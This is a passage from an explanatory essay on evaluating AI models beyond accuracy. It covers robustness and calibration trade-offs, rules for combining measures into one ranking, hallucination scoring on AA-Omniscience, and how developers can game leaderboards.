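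Ganesh tried to solve the problem by testing in advance, keeping only networks that ranked in the top 75%, and then the top 50%, on group accuracy, robustness, privacy and resistance to attack. Ganesh then gave the remaining networks four slightly different tests, with another age group, another photograph collection, another kind of noise and a stronger attack. The networks varied less than before on the age group and the attack, but just as much on the new photographs and the new noise. The extra measures therefore helped in choosing a model only when the later problems were similar to those already tested.

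### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about arithmetic. Suppose new conditions reduce one model's accuracy from 90% to 72%, and another's from 75% to 66%.

| Measure | Model that starts at 90% | Model that starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under new conditions | 72% | 66% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 80% | 88% |
| Distance from the ImageNet retest line | −7.7 points | +3.0 points |

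The 75% model is more robust by ratio, but the 90% model is still right more often. The last row uses the line from the ImageNet retest, which predicts 79.7% for a model that starts at 90% and 63.0% for one that starts at 75%. Researchers call the distance from such a line effective robustness. Miller and colleagues mostly compared accuracy itself, so they found that more accurate models stay more accurate. Hesse and colleagues used ratios, and Rabanser and colleagues do the same for agents.

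A ratio is useful for studying robustness separately from accuracy, but it can make a bad model look good. A program that guesses at random among ten categories is right 10% of the time under any conditions, so it keeps 100% of its accuracy. Someone choosing a model for known conditions should look at the accuracy under those conditions.

The choice of models matters as much as the formula. Hesse and colleagues repeated several earlier studies that had reached different conclusions and usually got the original result when they used similar models. One of these studies had found that training against attacks improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues found the same in three similar pairs of networks, where the average calibration error was 0.27 for ordinary networks and 0.09 for those trained against attacks. In a more varied set of 11 pairs, calibration tended to get worse with this training.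 Another study had found that networks which withstand attacks also cope well with corrupted images. The correlation was 0.65 among similar models but was not significant across all 326.

The choice of models can even reverse a result. Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and resistance to attack rise together across all 326 models, most of which had no special training against attacks. Ren and colleagues studied only image classifiers with such training, 63 in all, and found a correlation of −41.8% between the two. Both results can be true, because better designs and more data may raise accuracy and robustness together, while among models built to withstand attacks, greater robustness may come with some loss of accuracy.

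The strength of the test also matters. One basic attack changes every pixel by a small fixed amount, *ε*, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

altered image = image + *ε* × sign(gradient of the error)

The attacker uses the gradient to work out whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the error. With *ε* at 8/255, each pixel changes by about 3% of the full range from black to white. A stronger attack repeats this in several steps. Hesse and colleagues used both kinds to test 19 networks before and after a long training recipe called A1, which does not train against attacks. The share of accuracy the networks kept appeared to rise from 12% to 47%. Most of this apparent gain depended on the choice of attack, since under AutoAttack, a harder set of four attacks, the share rose only from 3% to 5%.

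### Improving calibration without changing any answer

Comparisons across models cannot settle what happens when a developer sets out to improve one property. For calibration, there is a method that leaves accuracy exactly as it was. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divides all the raw scores by the same number *T* first:

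probability of answer *i* = exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ sum over all answers *j* of exp(*zⱼ* ÷ *T*)

where *zᵢ* is the raw score for answer *i*. Suppose the raw scores for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0.

| Answer | Raw score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 84% | 63% |
| Dog | 1 | 11% | 23% |
| Fox | 0 | 4% | 14% |

Dividing by a positive number cannot change which score is highest, so the model still answers "cat", but with less confidence. Developers choose *T* by testing different values on examples the model has not trained on. For one network with 110 layers, this reduced expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

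This improvement doesn't change a model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard, whereas learning to abstain would lower it. A developer who cares only about rank therefore has no reason to make the improvement, even if it takes only an afternoon. When there are only two possible answers, the method keeps all predictions in the same order of confidence, so a person checking the least certain ones would check the same cases as before. A value of *T* that suits one hospital's scans also may not suit another's.

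Base language models only continue text, and developers train them further to make more helpful chat versions. This training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in the chat versions than in the base models.

### Changes that improve several properties

Some changes raise accuracy and most other properties together. Hesse and colleagues compared networks trained on the standard ImageNet data with versions of the same networks trained on a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. Training on the larger collection improved nearly every property, especially accuracy, calibration and robustness to corrupted images. However, Transformers became somewhat less resistant to attack, keeping 17% of their accuracy instead of 21%.

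Self-supervised training had similar benefits. The network first learns from unlabeled images, for instance by filling in hidden parts, and then trains on labeled examples. Across 25 comparisons, this method improved most of the properties other than calibration, and the share of accuracy kept under attack rose from 16% to 24%. Class balance improved, although Hesse and colleagues had expected it to worsen because unlabeled collections contain far more of some things than of others. They suggest that features learned without categories suit all categories more equally.

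These methods require more data and computing power but don't reduce accuracy. Good properties are correlated across published models in large part because developers with more resources can use them to improve many properties at once.

### What training against attacks costs

Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers accuracy. At each step, software alters the training images to raise the network's error as much as possible within a set limit, and the network learns from the altered images. In 11 comparisons, Hesse and colleagues found that this training raised the share of accuracy kept under attack from 12% to 52%. It also improved robustness to new image styles and increased reliance on shape, but it significantly lowered accuracy and class balance.

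One of these comparisons used ViT-B, a common Transformer. The ordinary version has an accuracy of 81%. A version trained against attacks has an accuracy of 77% and keeps 71% of that under AutoAttack, so it still gets about 55% of images right under attacks that leave ordinary networks with almost none. On corrupted images, the share of accuracy kept makes the attack-trained version look better, at 69% compared with 66%, but both versions get about 53% of those images right (0.77 × 0.69 and 0.81 × 0.66). For a user more worried about blur than sabotage, training against attacks therefore brings no improvement on corrupted images and lowers accuracy on clear ones by four points.

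### A case where the trade-off is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for some data, no training method can avoid a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In their example, a classifier has to distinguish two classes labeled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many weak features, each of which is mostly random noise but leans very slightly towards the correct label.

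Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label. That mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

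If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can move each weak feature's average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which lowers the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

One might try to combine the two, but the theorem limits what any combination can achieve. If *s* is the strong feature's accuracy, then

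accuracy under attack ≤ *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

With *s* at 95%, the multiplier is 19.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

The limit comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features disagree. They disagree on about 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. These inputs look the same either way, so the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, even with more data or a larger network. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of these conflicts, it makes errors on 1% of ordinary inputs and is right on 19% of attacked ones.

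### Whether real images force the trade-off

The proof works only if an attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible with real images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Even if an attacker altered images of a frog and a truck to resemble each other, the gap would shrink by at most 0.062, so the two could never become the same image. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in three other image collections.

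They proved that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Roughly, it gives each image the label of the closest class, and no permitted change can bring the image closer to another class. So the trade-off seen in practice must come from the training methods, not the images.

This answers the claim that robustness always reduces accuracy, but it does not give developers a way to avoid the loss. Building the ideal classifier would require knowing where every possible picture of a frog or truck lies, and developers have only a limited number of examples. Labeling each new CIFAR-10 picture by its nearest training picture, for example, produces many errors. Yang and colleagues found that existing training methods either did not make networks robust enough or made them do much worse on new images than on training images. More recent results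 from Hesse and colleagues show that developers still fall short of what is possible.

The trade-off can also affect some classes more than others. *GF-Score* (2026) calculated the guaranteed robustness of 22 image classifiers separately for each class. Models with higher overall robustness tended to have larger differences between classes. Two ImageNet models had positive overall scores but no guaranteed robustness for at least one class. Some of this pattern is expected, because a model with almost no robustness in any class cannot have large differences between them. But the same kinds of image were vulnerable across different training methods, which *GF-Score* attributes to the images themselves, since cats and dogs look more alike than most vehicles do. The model with the best average could therefore have no guaranteed robustness for the class a user most needs to protect.

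## Whether several measures can be combined into one ranking

CLIP-L/14 and ResNet-50 have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP is more robust, while ResNet-50 is better calibrated and far smaller. Ranking one above the other requires a rule for weighing these properties. Several rules are in use, and they can put different models first based on the same results.

### Five rules applied to four models

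Suppose four models have these scores, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better:

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 82 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 78 |

A weighted average multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, A averages 80 and B averages 79. B scores higher if calibration gets more than about 38% of the total weight and the other two measures split the rest evenly.

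A plain average makes little sense when the scales differ, for instance when one measure is a percentage and another is a number of parameters. An average in standard units avoids this by first converting every score:

standard score = (score − mean of the models) ÷ standard deviation of the models

Here B averages 0.81 and A averages 0.41, so B leads even with equal weights.

Mean win rate compares every pair of models on every measure and gives each model the share of its comparisons that it wins, so it uses only the models' order on each measure. HELM and several other benchmarks have ranked models this way.

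Minimum thresholds exclude any model that scores too low on some measure, and the remaining models are ranked by another. If the rule requires a calibration score of at least 75 and then ranks by accuracy, B ranks first because A falls below the threshold.

The most cautious rule is to keep only the models that no other model beats on every measure. B beats C and D on all three measures, so only A and B remain, in no particular order.

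### The QUBA score

After comparing 326 image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues ranked them with an average in standard units, which they call QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy):

QUBA = sum over nine properties of *wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *μᵢ*) ÷ *σᵢ*, divided by the sum of the weights *wᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the model's score on property *i*, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation across the collection, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of models. Calibration error and the number of parameters count negatively. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and the other four properties have 1 each. The weights add up to 6, so accuracy has one-sixth of the total weight.

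The Transformer EVA02-B/14 comes first with a score of 1.08, followed by Hiera-B-Plus with 1.03. ResNet-50 is 214th with −0.31, and CLIP-L/14 is 243rd with −0.65. CLIP does better than ResNet-50 on six of the nine properties and ties on accuracy, so it would rank higher on a simple count of properties. It ranks lower because its calibration error and size are much worse than usual.

Hesse and colleagues also doubled the weight of one property, or one group of properties, at a time. The top five stayed much the same when they emphasised accuracy, robustness, calibration or the two measures of shortcuts (object focus and shape bias), but Hiera models moved to the top when they emphasised class balance. A small lead on class balance is enough to change the order. EVA02's overall lead over Hiera-B-Plus is 0.05, which, multiplied by the total weight of 6, equals about 0.3 standard deviations on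 one property with a weight of 1. Doubling the weight of class balance therefore puts Hiera-B-Plus ahead if it leads EVA02 by more than about 0.3 standard deviations on that property. Hiera-B-Plus scores 0.93 on class balance and EVA02 scores 0.83.

In another test, they recalculated the means and standard deviations five times, each time from 100 randomly chosen models. The resulting rankings of all 326 models had an average correlation of 0.97. The score therefore depends little on which of these models are used to set the scale, but the result is not evidence that the weights suit any particular user.

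A useless model can also get a high average in standard units if one of its scores is extreme. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) tested language models alongside a program that ignores its input and always gives the most common label. The program is fast and small, and it gets perfect scores for fairness and robustness because those tests check whether an answer changes when someone alters a name or adds a typing error. On detecting hate speech, its F-score was 55, against 81 for the best model, DeBERTa. Even with half the weight on the F-score, the program's average in standard units was 0.24 and DeBERTa's was 0.23.

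### How two weak models can change the leader

Suppose only A and B are on the leaderboard. A wins on accuracy and robustness, and B wins on calibration, so A has a win rate of 2/3 and B has 1/3. Then C and D join. Each model now has nine comparisons, against three opponents on three measures.

| Measure | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness | 3 | 2 |
| Calibration | 0 | 3 |
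| Total | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Adding C and D puts B in the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. On calibration, C and D rank below B but above A, so they add to B's wins but not to A's. On accuracy and robustness, they rank below both A and B, so they add equally to both totals.

Adding the new models also reverses the ranking of A and B by their average in standard units. With only two models, A averages 0.33 and B averages −0.33. The new models' low accuracy raises the standard deviation on that measure from 5 to 9.6, so A's ten-point lead counts for less. They lower the standard deviation on calibration from 6 to 4.4, so B's lead there counts for more. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by keeping the means and standard deviations fixed when new models are added. Adding models doesn't change an average of the original scores.

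Such reversals also happen with real results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked models by their average position on accuracy, response time and answer length, which gives the same order as mean win rate. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, dropped Claude to fifth, below GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

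### Arrow's theorem

A better formula for combining ranks cannot remove every problem of this sort. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to benchmarks, with models as the candidates and measures as the voters. One might want a rule for combining rankings to meet five conditions:

- It accepts any possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It produces a complete ranking without contradictions, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C (social ordering).
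- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too (the Pareto condition).
- No single measure always decides the order (non-dictatorship).
- The order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With at least three models and two measures, no rule can meet all five.

Mean win rate violates independence, as the arrival of C and D showed. A majority vote, which puts A above B if more measures favour A, respects independence but can produce a contradiction. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the formal logic questions:

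| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model loses to one of the others, so none can be ranked first this way.

Ranking models by accuracy alone meets every condition except non-dictatorship, because the other measures have no effect on the ranking. This helps explain why accuracy leaderboards are so orderly.

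The theorem covers rules that use only ranks. A weighted average also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so it can fall outside the theorem, but someone has to decide how many points of calibration are worth one point of accuracy.

The theorem also covers every possible combination of rankings, while real measures often agree. Gordienko and colleagues tested small groups of models with various sets of measures, and a majority vote gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The vote was consistent in 100% of cases when the measures were three versions of accuracy, but in 81% when they were one version of accuracy, speed and brevity. Contradictions are therefore uncommon in any one comparison, though a search through many combinations found at least one contradiction in 51 of the 57 subjects.

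### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how strongly disagreement between tasks goes with an unstable overall ranking. Their measure of diversity is

diversity = 1 − 12*S* ÷ (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

for *n* tasks and *m* models. To find *S*, one adds up each model's ranks over all tasks, takes the difference between each total and the average total, and sums the squares of these differences. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. If one treats the three measures in the example as tasks, models A to D have rank totals of 6, 5, 9 and 10, so *S* is 17 and diversity is 0.62.

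One way to test the stability of a benchmark that averages scores is to replace some of the correct labels with random ones. This should not change the order of the models on any one task, but it can change the overall order. Suppose model A scores 80 and 60 on two tasks and model B scores 70 and 68, so A leads by an average of 70 to 69. If 40% of the labels on the first task become random, and a random label almost never matches a model's answer, the scores on that task fall to about 48 and 42. B then leads by about 55 to 54.

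A program searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb each ranking most:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of model pairs that switched order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that switched order and 0.77 with the largest change in rank. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt instead took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing results.

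These are worst cases, because the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which no benchmark designer would do by accident. Even when at least half the labels had to stay correct, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs of models switched order, and one model moved 45% of the maximum distance, or about 45 places out of 100.

In a ranking of models by trustworthiness, a measure that agrees with accuracy keeps the order stable but adds little information. Measures such as calibration, which Hesse and colleagues found to be less closely tied to the other properties, add more information but make the order depend more on how one combines the measures.

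### Letting users set the weights

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because people want different things from a model. A programmer of online games may need fast answers, while a researcher may care mostly about accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures such as model size, speed and energy use, and to let readers choose how much each measure counts and filter out unsuitable models.

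Dynaboard, a platform from Facebook AI and Stanford, combines several measures into one ranking. Ma and colleagues convert each measure into points of performance, using an exchange rate they estimate from the models on the leaderboard. If models differ by half a gigabyte of memory for each point of accuracy, on average, then a gigabyte saved is worth two points. By default, performance has half the weight and the other measures share the rest. With these weights, FastText, a small older model, ranked last of seven at judging whether a review is positive or negative. When the researchers split the weight between accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose to third, ahead of the T5 model, although it scored 53 on the task itself and T5 scored 73.

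Letting users set the weights suits a buyer who knows what the model is for, but it gives up the shared ranking that made leaderboards persuasive. Developers could also choose weights that favor their own model, such as equal weights for A or 40% on calibration for B. Fixed default weights would limit this, but most people would then probably quote the default ranking.

Readers may also not know how much weight they give each measure. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking what people would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or inferring their preferences from the models they use. Dynaboard's exchange rates can't substitute for these preferences because they reflect the trade-offs among existing models and change when new models arrive.

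### Thresholds that other scores cannot offset

In any weighted average, good scores on some measures can offset a bad score on another. If the reliability score for agents were an equal average of four parts including safety, gains of 0.03 in each of the other three would cancel a fall in safety from 0.99 to 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of safety and consistency before moving an agent from a restricted trial into real use.

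Thresholds can also replace weights for practical measures such as cost and response time. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) suggests setting a limit on either one and ranking the eligible search systems by accuracy. One could also require systems to match the best accuracy from earlier years, then rank those that qualify by cost. As long as the limits stay fixed, adding new systems cannot change which existing systems qualify or the order in which they rank.

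But a threshold only separates models that pass from models that fail. In the example, A's calibration score of 70 excludes it, however accurate it is, while a model scoring 75 is treated the same as one scoring 95. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and small tests make the result unreliable. On the 26 airline tasks in the agent study, a single violation would put an agent over a 1% limit. Yet an agent with a true violation rate of 5% would have a 26% chance of passing in a single run, if the tasks are independent (0.95²⁶). A safety threshold therefore needs a much larger test than a rough comparison does.

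### Giving up the single ranking

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a study of how to compare algorithms that search for a model's best settings, notes that benchmark designers usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. It quotes earlier researchers who admitted that their choice of method for combining rankings was "crucial and at the same time highly subjective". A partial ranking leaves two models unordered when the evidence conflicts.

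The list of unbeaten models can become too long to be useful. If 20 models have unrelated rankings on every measure, an average of between three and four remain unbeaten with two measures, about seven with three, and more than 19 with nine. Real measures overlap, so fewer would remain in practice, but Dynaboard's results for judging whether one sentence follows from another still show the problem. Of seven entries, only T5 and FastText lose to some other entry on all five measures. The program that ignores its input stays on the list because no other entry is faster, smaller or less sensitive to changes in the text.

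Gordienko and colleagues propose first checking whether a majority vote gives a consistent ranking. If it doesn't, they look for one model that beats every other, and failing that, they report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had one model that beat every other. In 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest group left out at least one model.

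This procedure needs no weights, but it ignores the size of the gaps between scores and depends on how many measures represent each property. A beats B by two measures to one, but B would win by three to two if the benchmark added two more calibration measures that also favoured B. A threshold can shorten the list without counting how many measures favour each model. In the Dynaboard example, requiring a performance score of at least 65 removes BERT and the program that ignores its input, leaving the user to choose among DeBERTa, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

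## Whether measuring trustworthiness changes what developers build

A better way of ranking models does little for users unless it changes what developers build. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, is useful for checking whether this happens. Its results go back to November 2025, and since January 2026 they have counted towards the Intelligence Index, a ranking that developers and business buyers watch closely, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs both, tests models independently of their developers.

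### How AA-Omniscience grades an answer

The original test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A language model gives each reply one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted.

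Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of questions with correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answers. Then

accuracy = *c*

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score uses an error penalty of 1, so answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, and not among all its answers. Since *p* + *i* + *a* equals 1 − *c*, the three measures are connected:

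net score = 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy))

Anyone who knows two of them can work out the third.

### Thirteen months of results

| Date | Leader by net score | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 48% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 54% | 88% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 50% |
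| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 65% or less | 64% or less |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | about 57% |

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page named only the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which had 65% accuracy. GPT-6 Astra was not among them, so its September figures are upper limits.

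When Claude Fable 5.2, the most reliable model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), did not know something, it still gave a wrong answer more often than not. Its net score of 67 and accuracy of 79% on the live results page mean that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was 12 ÷ 21, or 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

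The leader's share of wrong answers fell from about 31% to 12% over these thirteen months, a large gain for users, but its hallucination rate did not fall. If Fable 5.2 had the 48% rate of Claude 4.1 Opus, it would score 69 instead of 67. The whole rise in the top score therefore came from greater knowledge, not from a greater tendency to abstain.

The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026. It cut the set to 3,000 questions, removed those that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version, so the changes did not make high scores easier to get. The questions a strong model misses may also be more misleading than those a weaker model misses, which would raise the strong model's hallucination rate.

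### Models that learned to abstain

The leaders came from different companies, so a better test is to compare a model with its successor. The scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page of 4 March 2026 allow several such comparisons:

| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56%, 55% | 91%, 50% | 16, 33 |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 29%, 27% | 90%, 34% | −35, 2 |
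| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46%, 46% | 60%, 61% | 13, 14 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 41%, 52% | 73%, 87% | −2, 10 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20%, 26% | 67%, 89% | −33, −40 |

Google and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, cut their models' hallucination rates by 41 and 56 percentage points respectively, while accuracy hardly changed. The new models guessed far less often than the old ones. Both would have dropped slightly in a ranking based on accuracy alone.

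The Intelligence Index had started to count the hallucination rate in January, so the timing fits a response to it, although two months is very little time to notice a new ranking, retrain a model and release it. Developers also had other reasons to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues had published their argument against accuracy-only grading in September 2025, and by then OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini was already abstaining on half of the SimpleQA questions. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), before anyone could have trained a model for this test.

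Other developers had the same incentive, but two of their models, GPT-5.3 Codex and MiniMax-M2.5, guessed more than their predecessors. GPT-5.3 Codex still benefited overall, because its gain in accuracy outweighed the extra guessing. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quoted rates from the benchmark of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5, against 28% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GPT-6 Astra's rate of at most 64% in September suggests that OpenAI later changed its approach.

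The results show that a developer can quickly change how often its models abstain when it wants to, but they do not show that the benchmark motivated the change. Stronger evidence would be a model that also abstains more on tests its developer was not tracking, or without being told to. AA-Omniscience cannot test whether models abstain without being told to, because it instructs them to be cautious.

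Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample of the questions, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991. This doesn't prove that nobody has trained on the public questions, because Artificial Analysis chose the sample to match the private set, and the comparison dates from October 2026, when the sample was new. If a gap opens up later, it could be a sign that developers have trained on the public questions.

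### What the index pays for

In January 2026, the Intelligence Index gave accuracy and not hallucinating, the two parts of AA-Omniscience, a weight of 6.25% each. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% and 4% in June, and to 10% and 5% in version 5, released in October. AA-Omniscience's total weight has risen from 12.5% to 15%, but accuracy now has twice the weight of not hallucinating.

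A 5% weight for hallucination rate can affect which model ranks first. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. A model with a hallucination rate of 57% would gain 2.9 points by reducing that rate to zero without losing any right answers.

However, the index does not use the net score. As the methodology of Artificial Analysis sets out, it adds the two components separately:

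points in the index = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

This produces odd results. The first row below approximates Claude Fable 5.2, and the others are hypothetical:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Points in the index (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 10.04 |
| Turns a few abstentions into right answers | 80% | 12% | 8% | 68 | 10.00 |
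| Turns half its wrong answers into abstentions | 79% | 6% | 15% | 73 | 11.47 |
| Never abstains | 82% | 18% | 0% | 64 | 8.20 |
| Very cautious | 50% | 2% | 48% | 48 | 9.80 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 5.00 |

The model in the second row answers slightly more questions correctly than the one in the first and gives no more wrong answers, yet it scores lower. Its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% because its 12% of wrong answers is divided by 20% instead of 21%. That lowers its score by 0.14 points, while the additional right answers add only 0.10. The index also gives the very cautious model almost the same score as the first one, although their net scores differ by 19 points, and it gives a third of the available points to a program that never answers.

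These problems don't justify dropping the hallucination rate from the index, because it still rewards models for abstaining instead of guessing wrongly, as intended. But giving the net score the full 15% would keep that incentive without taking points from a model for learning something. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer playbook for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

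### A second number that nobody has to quote

A gentler approach is to publish a measure of trustworthiness next to the accuracy score but give it no weight. Humanity's Last Exam has reported calibration error this way since January 2025, based on the confidence that models give with each answer. In the first results, leading models answered nearly every question wrong with high confidence, and their calibration errors were above 70%.

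Accuracy on the exam was reported much more widely than calibration error. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 quoted an accuracy of 37.5% without tools, and no calibration error. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis added HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, to its index. HLE-Diamond uses the official prompt, which asks for a confidence score with every answer, so calculating calibration error would take almost no extra work. But Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy, for the whole test and for its reasoning and knowledge halves. The announcement of version 5 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, but not whether the model was less confident in the 32% of answers it got wrong.

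The hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience received more attention, probably because it counts towards a ranking. When it entered the index in January, VentureBeat gave it a separate section and reported that Google's two most accurate models had rates of 88% and 85%. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and "hallucination" is also easier to put in a headline than "calibration error". But both cases fit Kalai and colleagues' prediction that measures published beside an accuracy ranking have little influence.

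Artificial Analysis also builds requirements into how it scores individual tasks. AutomationBench-AA (5% weight) asks agents to carry out office work across simulated business apps. An agent that breaks something it was supposed to leave alone gets zero for the task, however much of the work it completed. FrontierCode 2.0 (15% weight) gives no points for a code change that fails any check a project's maintainers consider essential. Outside the main index, a legal benchmark gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, and a data-analysis benchmark counts a question only if the agent answers it correctly all five times. Artificial Analysis's separate Decision Index tests whether a model's decision stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options.

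Developers cannot leave these requirements out of an announcement, because they are part of the score. But a reader can no longer see how the agent did on each requirement separately. An agent that scores 60% may have left much of its work unfinished, or it may have finished nearly all of it but caused damage in four tasks out of ten.

### How leaderboards go wrong

Giving trustworthiness a place in the headline score also gives developers a reason to game it. Accuracy and preference leaderboards show what to expect.

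Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models there and published only the best results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises a company's score even if no version is better than the others. If the scores of 27 equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above their true level.

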